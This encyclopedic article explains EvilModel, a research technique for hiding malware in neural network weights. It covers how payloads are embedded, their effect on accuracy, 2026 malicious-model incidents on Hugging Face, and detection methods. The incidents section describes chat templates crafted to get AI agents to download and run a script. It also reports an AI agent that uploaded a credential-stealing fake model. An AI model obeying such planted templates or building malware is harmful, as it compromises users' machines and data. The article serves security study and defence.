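# EvilModel: hiding malware in the weights of a neural network

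## What EvilModel is and what it builds on

EvilModel is a method of hiding malicious software inside the file of a neural network. Zhi Wang, Chaoge Liu and Xiang Cui, three security researchers in China, introduced it in *EvilModel* (2021). A trained network is mostly a long list of numbers, which the file stores with much more precision than the network needs, and the method uses the spare precision to store malware. The researchers report hiding 36.9 MB of malware in a 178 MB copy of AlexNet, a well-known image classifier, which lowered its accuracy by about one percentage point. The hidden malware (the payload) cannot start by itself, so another program on the target computer must extract and run it.

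### Authors and publication

Wang and Cui belonged to the Institute of Information Engineering of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. IEEE ISCC's *Conference Program* (2021) gives that affiliation for both and lists Liu under the Academy itself. Vice's *Researchers Hid Malware Inside an AI's Neurons and It Worked Scarily Well* placed the authors at the University of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, which is close. Some other press reports named Cornell or Californian universities, and those are wrong. (Cornell hosts arXiv, the preprint server where the paper first appeared, which may explain part of the confusion.)

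The EvilModel paper was posted on arXiv on 19 July 2021 and was scheduled for 7 September at the IEEE Symposium on Computers and Communications, held in Athens and online. A much longer version, *EvilModel 2.0* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2021), followed two days later, with Jie Yin and Xutong Wang as additional authors. It added two more ways of placing a payload, a mechanism for triggering it, and a test on 550 doctored models built from ten common networks and 19 malware samples. The journal *Computers & Security* published it in 2022.

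The two papers have different headline figures, which accounts of the work sometimes confuse. Both figures are embedding rates, the size of the payload divided by the size of the model. The rate comes to a little under 21% for the AlexNet in the first paper, and the second paper reached 48.52%.

### Neurons, layers and the model file

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each of them a row of simple units, the neurons. A neuron takes in numbers x₁ to xₙ from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight of its own, adds up the products together with one further number, the bias, and puts the total through a fixed function f:

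y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Training adjusts a network's weights and biases over many examples until its outputs are right. Weights and biases are both parameters, though people often call them all "weights". Large networks had hundreds of millions or even billions of parameters by the time of the study, according to TechTalks' *Neural networks can hide malware, researchers find* (2021).

How many of those weights a layer holds depends on its type. In a fully connected layer, every neuron takes every output of the previous layer as input. A neuron with n inputs has n + 1 parameters, so a layer of m neurons has m(n + 1) parameters and, at four bytes each, takes up 4m(n + 1) bytes. A layer of 4,096 neurons with 4,096 inputs each has about 16.8 million parameters and takes up 67 MB. A convolutional layer needs far less space because it slides a small grid of weights across the image and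 uses the same weights at every position, which suits the detection of edges and textures that can appear anywhere. A layer of 256 such filters, each three by three and covering 256 channels, has about 590,000 parameters and takes up 2.4 MB. Older image classifiers such as AlexNet end in several large fully connected layers, which hold most of their parameters.

Developers distribute a trained network as one or more files, which hold the layout of the layers, the operations the layers carry out, and the values of the parameters. TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning framework, has traditionally kept the layout and operations in one file, the parameter values in another, and an index of where each value is stored in a third. EvilModel changes only the values, leaving the layers, their sizes and their connections as they were. The file remains a valid model that loads and classifies pictures.

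### Hiding data where it makes little difference

Steganography is the practice of hiding data inside other data. The textbook example uses a digital photograph. A computer stores each greyscale pixel as a number from 0 to 255, using eight binary digits, or bits. A brightness of 200 is 11001000. Changing the last bit makes it 201, which the eye can't tell apart from 200, while changing the first bit makes it 72, which leaves a visible dark speck. Someone can therefore hide a message in the last bits of successive pixels without visibly changing the picture. Security researchers call malware hidden inside other data stegomalware.

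Photographs can hide only a little data, though. At one bit per colour value, a 36.9 MB payload would need a picture of roughly 100 million pixels. Wang and colleagues give this low capacity as the reason images do not suit large malware. A neural network contains far more numbers than a photograph, and each is stored in more bits.

The models in the study stored every parameter as a float32, the standard 32-bit format for numbers with a fractional part. The format writes a number as ±1.m × 2ⁿ, like scientific notation in base two. One bit holds the sign. Eight bits hold the exponent n, which sets the number's scale (127 is added to n before storage to avoid negative values). The other 23 bits hold the mantissa m, the digits after the point, in descending order of importance.

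Those 32 bits make four bytes, some of which affect the weight's value far more than others. The first byte holds the sign and seven of the eight exponent bits. The second holds the last exponent bit and the top seven bits of the mantissa, and the third and fourth hold the rest of the mantissa. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a weight from a real network, −0.011762472800910473. If the first byte is fixed and the other three can take any value, the weight stays between about −0.0078 and −0.0313, so it keeps the right sign and roughly the right size. If the first two bytes are fixed, it stays between −0.01172 and −0.01178, a spread of about half a percent. Flipping just the highest exponent bit, which is in the first byte, would change the weight to about −4 × 10³⁶, which is too large for any network to use.

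The last two bytes of a float32 weight serve much the same purpose as the last bit of a pixel, except that they make up half of the number instead of an eighth.

### Earlier work

Four years before EvilModel, Song, Ristenpart and Shmatikov (2017), in *Machine Learning Models that Remember Too Much*, used the spare room in a model to smuggle data out instead of malware in. They imagined a company that trains a model on private documents with somebody else's training code. The code's supplier never sees the documents or the training, but later gets the finished model. The researchers asked whether the code could pack the documents into the model during training.

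Song and colleagues found several ways to hide training data in a model. The simplest was to write the data directly into the low-order bits of the parameters. Two others adjusted the parameters during training so that their values, or only their signs, corresponded to the secret data. One text classifier leaked 70% of its 10,000 training documents this way with no loss of accuracy. Another method worked for an attacker who could only send the model queries and see the answers. Song and colleagues used it to reconstruct 17 complete face images from a classifier that revealed one bit per query. They explained that an accurate model may use only a fraction of its raw capacity, which is also what EvilModel depends on.

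The step to malware came in December 2020. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *StegoNet*, described four ways of getting a malicious program into a network's parameters:

- LSB substitution (for "least significant bits") writes the payload over the low-order bits, as in a photograph.
- Resilience training overwrites whole parameters, freezes them, and then trains the rest of the network until its accuracy recovers.
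- Value-mapping searches for parameters whose bits already match a piece of the payload, or nearly do, and adjusts them where necessary.
- Sign-mapping uses nothing but the plus and minus signs, at one bit of payload per parameter.

The first and last of these closely resemble two of the encodings from 2017. Liu and colleagues devised the other three methods because LSB substitution fails on compressed models, the smaller networks that run on phones and other small devices. A compressed model may keep only eight bits per parameter, leaving hardly any to spare. The three methods scatter the payload across the network, so recovering it requires a separate list of which parameters hold it and in what order.

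The basic idea was therefore in circulation, and in public, about seven months before the first EvilModel paper appeared.

### What EvilModel added

Wang and colleagues criticize StegoNet on three grounds. Its embedding rate can't exceed about 15% without hurting the model's accuracy, small models suffer badly as the payload grows, and the lists and extra training make it impractical for a real attacker. They claim that their own methods are new in offering more capacity without this extra work. These methods write the payload into the parameters without any list, and *EvilModel 2.0* more than tripled the 15% rate.

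The claim about capacity needs some qualification. The 15% is the ceiling for resilience training, which Liu and colleagues meant for compressed models. For ordinary float32 models they had published a survey of how much room LSB substitution could use without hurting accuracy, and the numbers were already large:

| Model | Size | Spare bits per parameter (of 32) | Spare room | Share of the file |
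|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 227 MB | 21 | 152 MB | 67% |
| GoogLeNet | 27 MB | 20 | 16 MB | 59% |
| VGG-16 | 515 MB | 19 | 312 MB | 61% |
| ResNet-50 | 96 MB | 16 | 47 MB | 49% |

All four shares are above the 48.52% of *EvilModel 2.0*, which comes from half substitution. This method keeps the first two bytes of each parameter and replaces the last two, so it is hard to distinguish from LSB substitution with 16 bits. But Liu and colleagues were thinking of payloads of around 100 kilobytes and had little reason to fill the space they had found. Wang and colleagues filled it with real malware in ten different networks and measured what happened to each. Others had already had the idea, so the more solid part of the contribution seems to be a good deal of evidence that the simple approach works at scale.

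### The attack the authors had in mind

EvilModel has a fairly modest threat model (a statement of what an attacker can do and wants). The attacker takes a working neural network, hides a payload in its parameters, and delivers the result to the victim by an ordinary route, such as a model hub (a public site for downloading models) or the update channel of an application that uses a neural network. The victim's computer already runs a program called the receiver, which the attacker controls or has tampered with. The receiver extracts the payload from the model and runs it.

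Unlike EvilModel, StegoNet assumed that the victim's machine is isolated from the attacker, so the model package has to contain everything the attack needs, including the code that triggers the payload. For the trigger, Liu and colleagues relied on weaknesses in how some software unpacks model files. EvilModel's parameters are purely data, and the receiver extracts the payload from them.

EvilModel gives the attacker a discreet way to deliver large malware. The receiver can be small and contain nothing obviously malicious until the model arrives. Most of the malware travels inside the model, a kind of file that people expect to be big and can't read by eye. Wang and colleagues list as a strength that the method "does not rely on system vulnerabilities". That is fair for the delivery of the payload, but it leaves out the receiver, which the attacker must still get onto the victim's computer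 by some other means.

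## How the data fits into the weights and what it costs in accuracy

All three EvilModel methods overwrite part of each weight with the payload, but they differ in how much they overwrite. Wang and colleagues explain them using the weight from the previous section, −0.011762. A computer stores this weight as four bytes, written in hexadecimal as BC, 40, B7 and 63, which together encode −1.5056 × 2⁻⁷.

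### One weight, three methods

Half substitution keeps BC and 40 and replaces the last two bytes with payload. This changes the weight by less than half a percent, whatever the payload bytes are. The method keeps seven bits of every weight's mantissa, so no weight can change by more than one part in 128, or about 0.8%.

Most significant byte (MSB) reservation keeps only the first byte, BC. The second byte contains the last bit of the exponent, so overwriting it can leave the example weight anywhere between two-thirds and 2.7 times its original size.

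Fast substitution replaces the same three bytes and also sets the first byte to 3C for a positive weight or BC for a negative one. The example weight already begins with BC, so both methods give the same result for it. In the neuron that Wang and colleagues sampled, about 63% of the weights began with 3C or BC. The method changes the rest so that their absolute values also fall between 0.0078 and 0.0313.

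Fast substitution distorts small weights the most. The sampled neuron had 2,048 connection weights, of which 97 were smaller than 0.001, and the method makes each of those at least eight times larger. An input with a weight near zero hardly affects the neuron's output, but after substitution it counts about as much as any other input. The method is quicker, though, because the embedding program doesn't have to take each weight apart.

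In theory the three-byte methods can fill 75% of a model and half substitution only 50%. The experiments reversed that order.

### The AlexNet experiment

The first paper, *EvilModel*, used only fast substitution. For the main experiment, the researchers trained an AlexNet on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes. This network has two fully connected hidden layers of 4,096 neurons each, followed by a small output layer. Each neuron in the second of these layers has 4,096 connection weights, so it can hold 12 KB of payload at three bytes per weight. The researchers replaced more and more neurons in one layer and measured the accuracy as they went.

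The network's accuracy started at 93.75%. It was 93.63% with a quarter of the second layer's neurons replaced and 93.11% with half replaced, then declined more steeply. It fell below 90% at about 2,900 neurons and below 80% at about 3,290. With the whole layer replaced, it was around 10%, the same as guessing among ten classes. An attacker willing to lose one percentage point of accuracy could replace 2,285 neurons, enough to hide 26.8 MB.

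The network had 93.11% accuracy after the researchers replaced half of one layer with malware. That layer holds a little over a third of the network's weights, so about 18% of all weights had changed. The 24 MB payload made up less than 14% of the 178 MB file.

The better-known figure of 36.9 MB depends on retraining. The researchers held the altered layer fixed and let the other layers adjust during one more pass through the training data. They could then replace 3,150 neurons and stay within one point of the original accuracy. This worked only for a network with batch normalization, a technique that keeps a layer's outputs in a standard range. A second AlexNet without it, originally 93.44% accurate, barely recovered even after several more rounds of retraining.

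The researchers reached both figures by writing the same small malware sample into the layer repeatedly. The samples in this experiment were 78 KB or smaller, and none filled more than five neurons. Using copies instead of one large program probably makes little difference to accuracy. The experiment measured how much data the layer could hold, but it did not test the delivery of a real 36.9 MB payload, which was only calculated.

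### Why layers differ

The first fully connected layer tolerated replacement much less well than the second. In the network with batch normalization, accuracy fell by one percentage point after replacing 55 neurons (about 1 MB) in the first layer, compared with 2,285 neurons (about 26.8 MB) in the second. Without batch normalization the gap was narrower, and the same drop took 600 neurons in the first layer and 2,020 in the second. The convolutional layers, which have few weights, also tolerated replacement less well than the second fully connected layer.

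Part of the reason is that the network applies each convolutional weight at every position in the picture, so one bad value causes errors everywhere, while it uses each fully connected weight only once per picture. A layer's position also matters. Errors in the first fully connected layer reach all 4,096 neurons of the second, while errors in the second reach only the ten output neurons, each of which adds up 4,096 values and can tolerate a good deal of noise.

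Closeness to the output can't be the only thing that protects a layer, though, because Wang and colleagues found that later convolutional layers were more sensitive than earlier ones.

### Ten networks and 19 samples

*EvilModel 2.0* tested all three methods more broadly on ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The researchers used ten public, already trained networks, from SqueezeNet at 4.74 MB to VGG19 at 548 MB, and 19 malware samples from 8 KB to 19.94 MB. The sample didn't fit in 20 of the 570 combinations of method, network and sample, which leaves the 550 altered models.

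The table gives the accuracy of six of the networks, each with the largest sample that fitted under all three methods.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Payload | Share of the file | MSB reservation | Fast substitution | Half substitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 74.2% | 19.94 MB | 4% | 74.2% | 74.2% | 74.2% |
| ResNet50 | 76.1% | 19.94 MB | 20% | 63.7% | 59.5% | 76.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 62.5% | 19.94 MB | 40% | 58.1% | 0.5% | 62.4% |
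| ResNet18 | 69.8% | 19.94 MB | 45% | 37.6% | 20.9% | 69.7% |
| MobileNet | 71.9% | 5.35 MB | 39% | 12.0% | 0.2% | 71.9% |
| SqueezeNet | 58.2% | 2.30 MB | 49% | 2.6% | 0.8% | 58.2% |

A tiny change to nearly every weight evidently does far less harm than a large change to somewhat fewer weights. To store the 19.94 MB sample in ResNet18, half substitution has to alter almost 90% of the network's weights, and the three-byte methods only about 60%. Yet half substitution lowered accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point, while MSB reservation lowered it by 32 points and fast substitution by 49.

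SqueezeNet held the largest payload relative to its size, with 2.30 MB making up 48.52% of the file, close to the theoretical limit of 50%. Its accuracy rose by 0.048 percentage points, but that is only 24 of the 50,000 test images, so there is no reason to consider it an improvement.

Under the three-byte methods, a 372 KB sample cut SqueezeNet's accuracy from 58% to about 42%, and a 3.4 MB sample left it at 0.3% or less, where guessing gives 0.1%. MobileNet tolerated larger payloads, but the 3.4 MB sample still reduced its accuracy to 65.3% under MSB reservation and 24.3% under fast substitution. A given payload takes up a larger share of the weights in a small network. SqueezeNet also consists entirely of convolutional layers, so it has no large fully connected layer like the one that took most of the damage in AlexNet. VGG19, a much larger network, lost almost no accuracy, but its payload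 of 4% was too small to be much of a test.

Wang and colleagues accepted an accuracy loss of up to three percentage points. Within that limit, the best embedding rates were 15.9% for fast substitution, 25.73% for MSB reservation and 48.52% for half substitution. Fast substitution and MSB reservation have a higher maximum capacity than half substitution, but they stored much less at an acceptable loss.

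#### How far the tables can be trusted

The published accuracies for the three largest networks (VGG19, VGG16 and AlexNet) look odd. For all 19 samples, the figures under MSB reservation and fast substitution agree to the last digit. That digit corresponds to a single test picture, and two methods that leave different values in the weights should not match that closely. The paper's only comment is that the methods show no apparent difference on larger models.

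The other oddity is GoogLeNet under fast substitution. Its accuracy stays at exactly the clean value of 62.462% for 17 samples in a row, up to 7.1 MB, then drops to 51.3% at 12.8 MB. The first 7 MB may have gone into the network's auxiliary branches, which help during training but aren't used to classify pictures afterwards. If so, those 17 results are weak evidence of how much damage the part that classifies pictures can take. The results for half substitution have neither problem.

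#### The comparison with StegoNet

To compare their methods with the four in StegoNet, the researchers devised a score. With accuracy and capacity weighted equally, it is

Q = (E + 0.1) / ((I + 0.1) × P)

where E is the embedding rate, I is the share of the original accuracy that the model loses, and P is a penalty between 1 and 1.2 for extra work such as retraining. The 0.1 keeps tiny losses from dominating the result. Averaged over six networks and seven samples, half substitution came first with 1.69. Second was StegoNet's value-mapping with 1.15, ahead of MSB reservation (1.11) and fast substitution (1.07). The claim to have improved on StegoNet therefore rests on half substitution alone.

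Even the comparison with StegoNet's LSB substitution may not be quite fair. That method scored only 0.97, largely because it greatly reduced the accuracy of the small networks. With a 372 KB sample, MobileNet's accuracy fell to 0.2%, compared with 71.9% under half substitution. But the two methods are nearly the same, so a gap that large probably comes from different copies of the network, perhaps compressed ones in StegoNet's case.

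### How many bits a weight can spare

Replacing whole bytes shows only roughly how much data the weights can hold before accuracy drops. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), a group around Mark Stamp at San José State University, later tested the limit one bit at a time in *Steganographic Capacity of Deep Learning Models*. They trained three networks to sort malware into ten families, then overwrote the lowest bits of every weight with text from *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, starting with one bit and working up to all 32. Accuracy held until about 21 bits per weight were overwritten in a simple fully connected network, 22 in a convolutional one and 24 in a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and then fell steeply.

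In a follow-up, *On the Steganographic Capacity of Selected Learning Models*, Agrawal, Jou and colleagues (2023) extended the test to ten kinds of model and found between 19 and 27 spare bits per 32-bit weight. The 27 was for a support vector machine, an older technique that isn't a neural network, and the highest figure for a neural network was 25. These counts depend somewhat on how much accuracy loss is accepted. The fully connected network had 21 spare bits in the first study but 19 in the second, because Agrawal and colleagues stopped as soon as accuracy had dropped by one point.

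They also found an exception in InceptionV3, an image classifier they had adapted to recognize malware. It had 25 spare bits in the layers they had retrained but only 14 in the rest. This may be related to the unusual task, since the network had learned from photographs and now had to classify program files drawn as pictures. Mei and Stamp (2025), in *Energy Considerations for Large Pretrained Neural Networks*, found 20 spare bits in the same type of network when it classified ordinary photographs.

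Mei and Stamp's tests of nine ImageNet classifiers are the closest check on *EvilModel 2.0*. The number of expendable bits per weight was 24 in AlexNet, 20 in VGG16, 19 in ResNet18 and ResNet50, and 18 in the two lowest networks. These results may not fully apply to hidden malware, because the researchers were shrinking models to save electricity and set the low bits to zero instead of filling them with data. Zeroing is probably less harmful to accuracy, since it only moves weights toward zero. The paper also gives two different starting accuracies for AlexNet, 60.6% and 51.1%, so its figure of 24 is less reliable than the others.

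These numbers explain most of Wang and colleagues' results. Half substitution uses 16 bits of each weight, which is below the limit of every network here except the adapted InceptionV3. The three-byte methods use 24, and few networks can lose that many bits in every weight without losing much accuracy. These methods did little harm only when the payload left most of the weights unchanged.

### Language models

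Nearly all of this evidence comes from classifiers with float32 weights. The researchers judged them by accuracy, which measures only whether the top answer is right, so a model can change without affecting its score. When Wang and colleagues replaced one neuron in a small face classifier, accuracy stayed the same, but the model's confidence in its answer for one picture rose from 88.9% to 93.8%. This matters little for a classifier, but a language model uses probabilities to pick each word, so such shifts can add up over a long text.

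Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MEASER*, measured the effect on four language models with 4 to 13 billion parameters, which store each weight in 16 bits. They replaced the lowest bits with payload data and tracked the share of exam questions the models answered correctly and their perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. In most layers, performance dropped sharply once they replaced 11 bits. The usual 16-bit format has a ten-bit mantissa, so the eleventh bit is the first that belongs to the exponent, which would explain why the drop occurs there.

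Perplexity worsened before accuracy did. Some damaged models still gave the right answer but could no longer write proper sentences, while others wrote fluently but got the facts wrong. A test that counts only correct answers would miss the loss of fluency, and no experiment in the two EvilModel papers could have detected it.

Many people run language models in even smaller formats, with eight or four bits per weight. Tan and colleagues found that accuracy dropped sharply when they replaced four bits of each 8-bit weight or two bits of each 4-bit weight. They conclude that a payload could still make up 37.5% of an 8-bit model or 25% of a 4-bit one. These figures look too high because they assume that every weight in the model carries data. When the researchers altered a whole model at once, replacing even one bit per weight clearly damaged it. Changes had little noticeable effect only when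 they were confined to a single layer.

The EvilModel percentages don't carry over to the language models that Wood and Stringer (2026) examined in *Permutation-Based Stegomalware in Large Language Models*. Those models come in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that is in effect a float32 without its last two bytes, which are the bytes that half substitution fills. Wood and Stringer tested a different, nearly lossless method on the same models, and it could hide about 714 KB in Mistral 7B, which has about seven billion parameters.

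## Why a hidden payload does not run by itself

A computer runs a program only when something directs the processor to treat its bytes as instructions, and nothing does that with a network's weights. When an application loads a model, it copies the weights into memory as an array of numbers. When it uses the model, it multiplies those numbers by others and adds up the results. A weight whose last two bytes come from a piece of ransomware goes through the same arithmetic, so at worst it makes the model's answer wrong.

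Half substitution also splits the payload into two-byte pieces, separated by two bytes of the original weights, so a processor that somehow began to execute the array would read only nonsense. Wang and colleagues similarly explain that antivirus engines ignored their models because the models "are not executable programs".

Other code must therefore extract the payload from the weights, reassemble it and run it. In EvilModel, the receiver does this. It must be given in advance the payload's location and how it was embedded, so it works only with models prepared for it. In the *EvilModel 2.0* demonstration, the receiver was part of a program that the researchers wrote to stand in for real video software.

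### The reactions of 2021

A week after the first paper appeared, Tech Newsday's *Researchers Prove Malware Can Be Hidden Inside AI Models* (2021) described the technique as a way to hide malware, not to execute it. Lukasz Olejnik, a cybersecurity researcher and consultant, told Motherboard, Vice's technology section, that the study was good research, but he doubted that the method offers an attacker much. Antivirus software would have trouble finding such a payload, but "only because nobody is looking in there". Extracting the payload could expose the attacker, since security software can recognize the reassembled malware. An attacker who can run a receiver on a computer may also already control that computer and so have less reason to hide more malware on it.

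The researchers' data support the warning about extraction. They checked that the extracted files matched the originals exactly, and at least half of the antivirus engines they consulted had detected each of the eight samples from the AlexNet experiment before it was embedded in a model. Hiding malware in the weights therefore protects it in transit and in storage, but not when it runs. An attacker could use malware that no engine detects yet, but hiding such malware would be less useful.

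The argument about control is harder to judge. The researchers did not answer Motherboard's request for comment, but the introduction to *EvilModel* indirectly addresses the argument. In botnets, ransomware and espionage campaigns, attackers keep sending commands and new tools to machines after infecting them, and defenders could notice any of these transfers. Some malware has hidden its commands in Twitter posts or bitcoin transactions, which are suitable for short messages but not for large programs. A model has room for large programs, and routine model updates could deliver them unnoticed.

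This answers part of the objection. An attacker with limited control of a computer may well want to bring in a larger tool unseen. But the attacker could also download an encrypted file from an ordinary website. Encryption hides the contents just as well and works on computers that have never run a neural network. Wang and colleagues consider encryption when discussing DeepLocker, an earlier IBM design, and object that an encrypted payload is conspicuous on the victim's machine. A model does look like a normal large file, at least on a computer that already uses models.

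An attacker who can tamper with an application's updates can often replace its program code too, and then has no need to hide malware in the weights. The method makes more sense when an application downloads its models from a public hub, or when the update channel carries only models. In both cases, it still requires a receiver to extract and run the malware.

The security expert Bruce Schneier called the research interesting, but a commenter signing as "FA" below *Hiding Malware in ML Models* (2021), a post on his blog Schneier on Security, found nothing new in the paper. FA wrote that hidden data becomes malware only when something extracts and executes it. FA saw the real fault in that step and asked why people still used software that does this by design. Another commenter compared this to the decision to put the BASIC programming language into a word processor.

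FA was largely right about originality, given StegoNet and the work of Song and colleagues. The complaint about software doesn't really fit EvilModel, because the receiver is the attacker's own program and no standard software extracts anything from the weights. But it fits the way people stored and shared models very well.

### Model files that run code

For years, the usual way to save a model in PyTorch, a popular machine-learning framework, relied on pickle, Python's built-in module for saving objects. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, which Python carries out when it loads the file. Some of the about 70 kinds of instruction can call any Python function, as HiddenLayer, an AI security company, explains. Anyone who loads a stranger's pickle without restrictions therefore runs whatever commands the stranger put in it, before the model has processed any input.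 Python's documentation includes a warning about this.

Pickle is not the only format that can run code when a model is loaded. HiddenLayer compared 16 ways of storing a model and listed nine that could do so at the time.

Python files bundled with a model can also run a hidden payload. Some models include such files, often because their design is too new for the standard software. Hugging Face's widely used Transformers library runs them only if the user has turned on a setting to trust remote code. With the setting on, loading the model runs whatever code its publisher put in those files.

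Either route can supply the missing receiver. HiddenLayer set out to put a payload in the weights of a ResNet18 and, in the same file, code that runs when someone loads the model. StegoNet's payload was meant to start in much the same way. This considerably weakens Olejnik's objection, because the attacker only needs the victim to load the model and doesn't need prior control of the computer.

But an attacker who can run code in this way may not need to hide malware in the weights. The code can download the malware, or the attacker can include it as an ordinary file in the same package, and both are less work than steganography. Hiding the payload in the weights would help mainly when the computer has no internet connection, or when someone inspecting the package would notice an extra program but miss the code that extracts one.

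### What safetensors prevents

Hugging Face developed the safetensors format as a safer way to store weights. A safetensors file lists the names, shapes and number format of the arrays, followed by the numbers. It has no place for instructions, so loading it runs no code from the file. The loader also rejects a file if the arrays it describes don't fill it exactly, according to Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*. A file with a program appended to the end therefore won't load.

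None of this affects a payload in the weights. Any combination of 32 bits is valid in float32, so the loader has no reason to reject altered weights, and converting an older file to safetensors at the same precision copies them exactly. But safetensors does prevent the file itself from starting the payload. The attacker therefore needs a separate receiver again, and Olejnik's objection applies in full.

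The protection also covers only the safetensors file itself. A model's repository (its folder on the hub) usually contains several other files, which can include malicious Python code. Conversion to the format has also been a weak point. HiddenLayer's *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face* showed how an attacker could take over a conversion service on the hub and tamper with the models people submitted to it.

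### Attacks on model hubs

On 26 November 2026 Düzgün, who publishes under the name Malspark, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. Five were malicious, and users had downloaded them 2,428 times by the next day. All five contained language models in GGUF, a format popular with people who run models on their own computers. Hugging Face had 226,310 GGUF repositories, according to *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026).

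Two of the five, which accounted for 1,946 of the downloads, carried an 11.47 MB Windows trojan that steals passwords and gives the attacker remote control. The trojan was stored after the weights, not in them. A GGUF file records where its weights end, and the software that runs the model never reads past that point.

KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) points out that loading these files did not start the trojan. The attacker relied on the chat template, a short script in the file that turns a conversation into the text the model reads. An altered template made the model begin its replies with a command that would unpack and start the trojan if the user ran it, so the victim would do the receiver's job. The account had first uploaded both files with harmless templates and changed the templates a few days later, so copies downloaded before the change contain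 the trojan but not the command.

The other three models contained no trojan. Their templates tried to get AI agents with command-line access to download and run a script.

Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November, but one of the malicious files was still available from Ollama, another source of models. Nobody knows how many computers the attackers infected. Düzgün refers to more than 2,400 victims in the headline, but acknowledges in the article that a download count is not a count of people.

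The older trick of attaching malware to the end of a harmless file evidently works better with model files than *EvilModel* suggested. The paper had dismissed it because antivirus engines detect it easily, but antivirus and pickle scanners raised no alert on the two files with the trojan, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026). One reason may be that Hugging Face scans only files under 2 GB for viruses, according to KIberblick, and many language models are larger. Appending a program also doesn't reduce the model's accuracy and requires no knowledge of neural networks, so these attackers had little reason to alter the weights.

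The weights mattered even less in a case that the software security company JFrog published on 24 November 2026. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports that an AI agent had uploaded a fake Llama model that stole passwords and access keys. The malicious code was in bundled Python files, with copies in two pickle files. PyTorch 2.6 and later versions block such pickles by default, but that doesn't protect a user who has agreed to run the bundled code. Five hours later the same account published a second model, which had no weights, and Hugging Face showed no warning for it. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

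Other incidents from 2026 follow the same pattern. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a copy of an OpenAI release that came with a script that downloaded a password stealer. The repository showed over 200,000 downloads before Hugging Face removed it. In October, a wave of fake copies of Qwen2, a Chinese language model, mined cryptocurrency on victims' computers. Antipov's *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (2026) reports that one of the most popular copies contained no neural network.

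Larger surveys have also concentrated on code. *Models Are Codes* (2024) introduced a scanner called MalHug, which ran for more than three months on a copy of Hugging Face at the Chinese company Ant Group. It scanned over 705,000 models and identified 91 as malicious. The Next Web (2026) reports that the security company Protect AI flagged about 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious" issues in 51,700 of more than four million models. That category is much broader than confirmed attacks.

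### Whether any attack has used the weights

The attackers did not hide malware in the values of the weights in any of these incidents. Düzgün, in a short review of earlier work, also treats EvilModel as a laboratory study. File names can be misleading. Ali (2026), in *Malicious ML Model Report*, found a repository whose malicious files had "weights" in their names, but the harm came from pickle code that ran on loading.

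The scans are only weak evidence that no such payload exists, because they checked for other things. Düzgün's tool checks chat templates and the bytes that follow the weights, and it leaves the weights unchanged when it rebuilds a suspicious file. A payload hidden in the weights would probably pass the check and would certainly remain in the rebuilt file. MalHug checks for malicious code in scripts and in the instructions that unpack a model, so it would also be unlikely to detect data that never executes.

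These tools would be more likely to catch a self-starting model like the one HiddenLayer set out to build, because its loading code is the sort of code MalHug looks for. In the attack that Wang and colleagues described, the hub would hold only a model that works normally, and the receiver, which is the part that could reveal the attack, would be on the victim's computer. If anyone has carried out such an attack, the evidence is more likely to come from investigating an infected machine than from scanning a model hub.

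## How hidden payloads are detected or destroyed

In 2021 hardly any security tools examined the values of a model's weights, so Wang and colleagues tested their doctored models with tools made for other purposes, then with a simple comparison of their own.

### The researchers' own tests

EvilModel tested a random selection of its malware-carrying models on VirusTotal, a website that scanned them with 58 antivirus engines. None raised an alarm. VirusTotal identified the files as zip archives because that is the format PyTorch uses to save models. Antivirus engines look largely for byte sequences from known malware, and the embedding had split those sequences into pieces of two or three bytes. The test shows that common antivirus products don't reassemble the pieces, though a tool that did might find the payload easily.

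The researchers next tried steganalysis, the detection of hidden data. They converted all 550 models to greyscale images and ran StegExpose, a toolkit with four classic methods for finding data hidden in images. They scored each method by the probability that it rates a doctored file as more suspicious than a clean one, so 0.5 is chance. The scores were only slightly above 0.5, and fast substitution was the hardest to detect. *MalModel* (2024) similarly reports that StegExpose gave the same scores to clean models and models containing malware.

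Neither result is surprising, because the classic methods look for disturbances in the usual similarity between neighbouring pixels in a photograph. Neighbouring weights aren't similar in this way, and their last bits look random even with nothing hidden in them. Wang and colleagues also included ordinary documents in their clean group, which makes the scores harder to interpret.

Entropy measures how evenly a file uses the 256 possible byte values. The maximum is 8 bits per byte, and encrypted or compressed files come close to it. A clean ResNet18 had an entropy of 7.3829. After a 19.94 MB malware sample was embedded by half substitution, filling 45% of the file, the entropy was 7.3821. The four clean networks in this test ranged from 7.383 to 7.445, a far larger difference than the one between the two ResNet18 files.

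Entropy changed greatly only in SqueezeNet, where fast substitution with a 3.4 MB sample lowered it from 7.387 to 7.068. The method had set the first byte of almost every weight to one of two values. But that model's accuracy had already dropped to 0.1%, so the damage would be obvious without an entropy test. Wang and colleagues suggest that entropy could help a defender who knows the clean model's value, but a defender who has the clean model can compare the two files directly.

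The last test did locate a payload. The researchers converted the weights of a MobileNet back into bytes, layer by layer, and measured how much each layer overlapped with the malware. One fully connected layer had a clearly higher overlap than the others. The comparison worked because the researchers knew which sample they had embedded. They propose checking models against a large malware collection, which would be slower but feasible. This would still miss any malware not in the collection.

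### Detectors built for weights

Daniel Gilkarov and Ran Dubin of Ariel University built the first detectors specifically for data hidden in a model's weights (*Steganalysis of AI Models LSB Attacks*, 2023). They took thousands of very small image classifiers and made altered copies, overwriting the lowest 1 to 23 bits of every weight. They then trained ordinary machine-learning classifiers to tell the originals from the altered copies.

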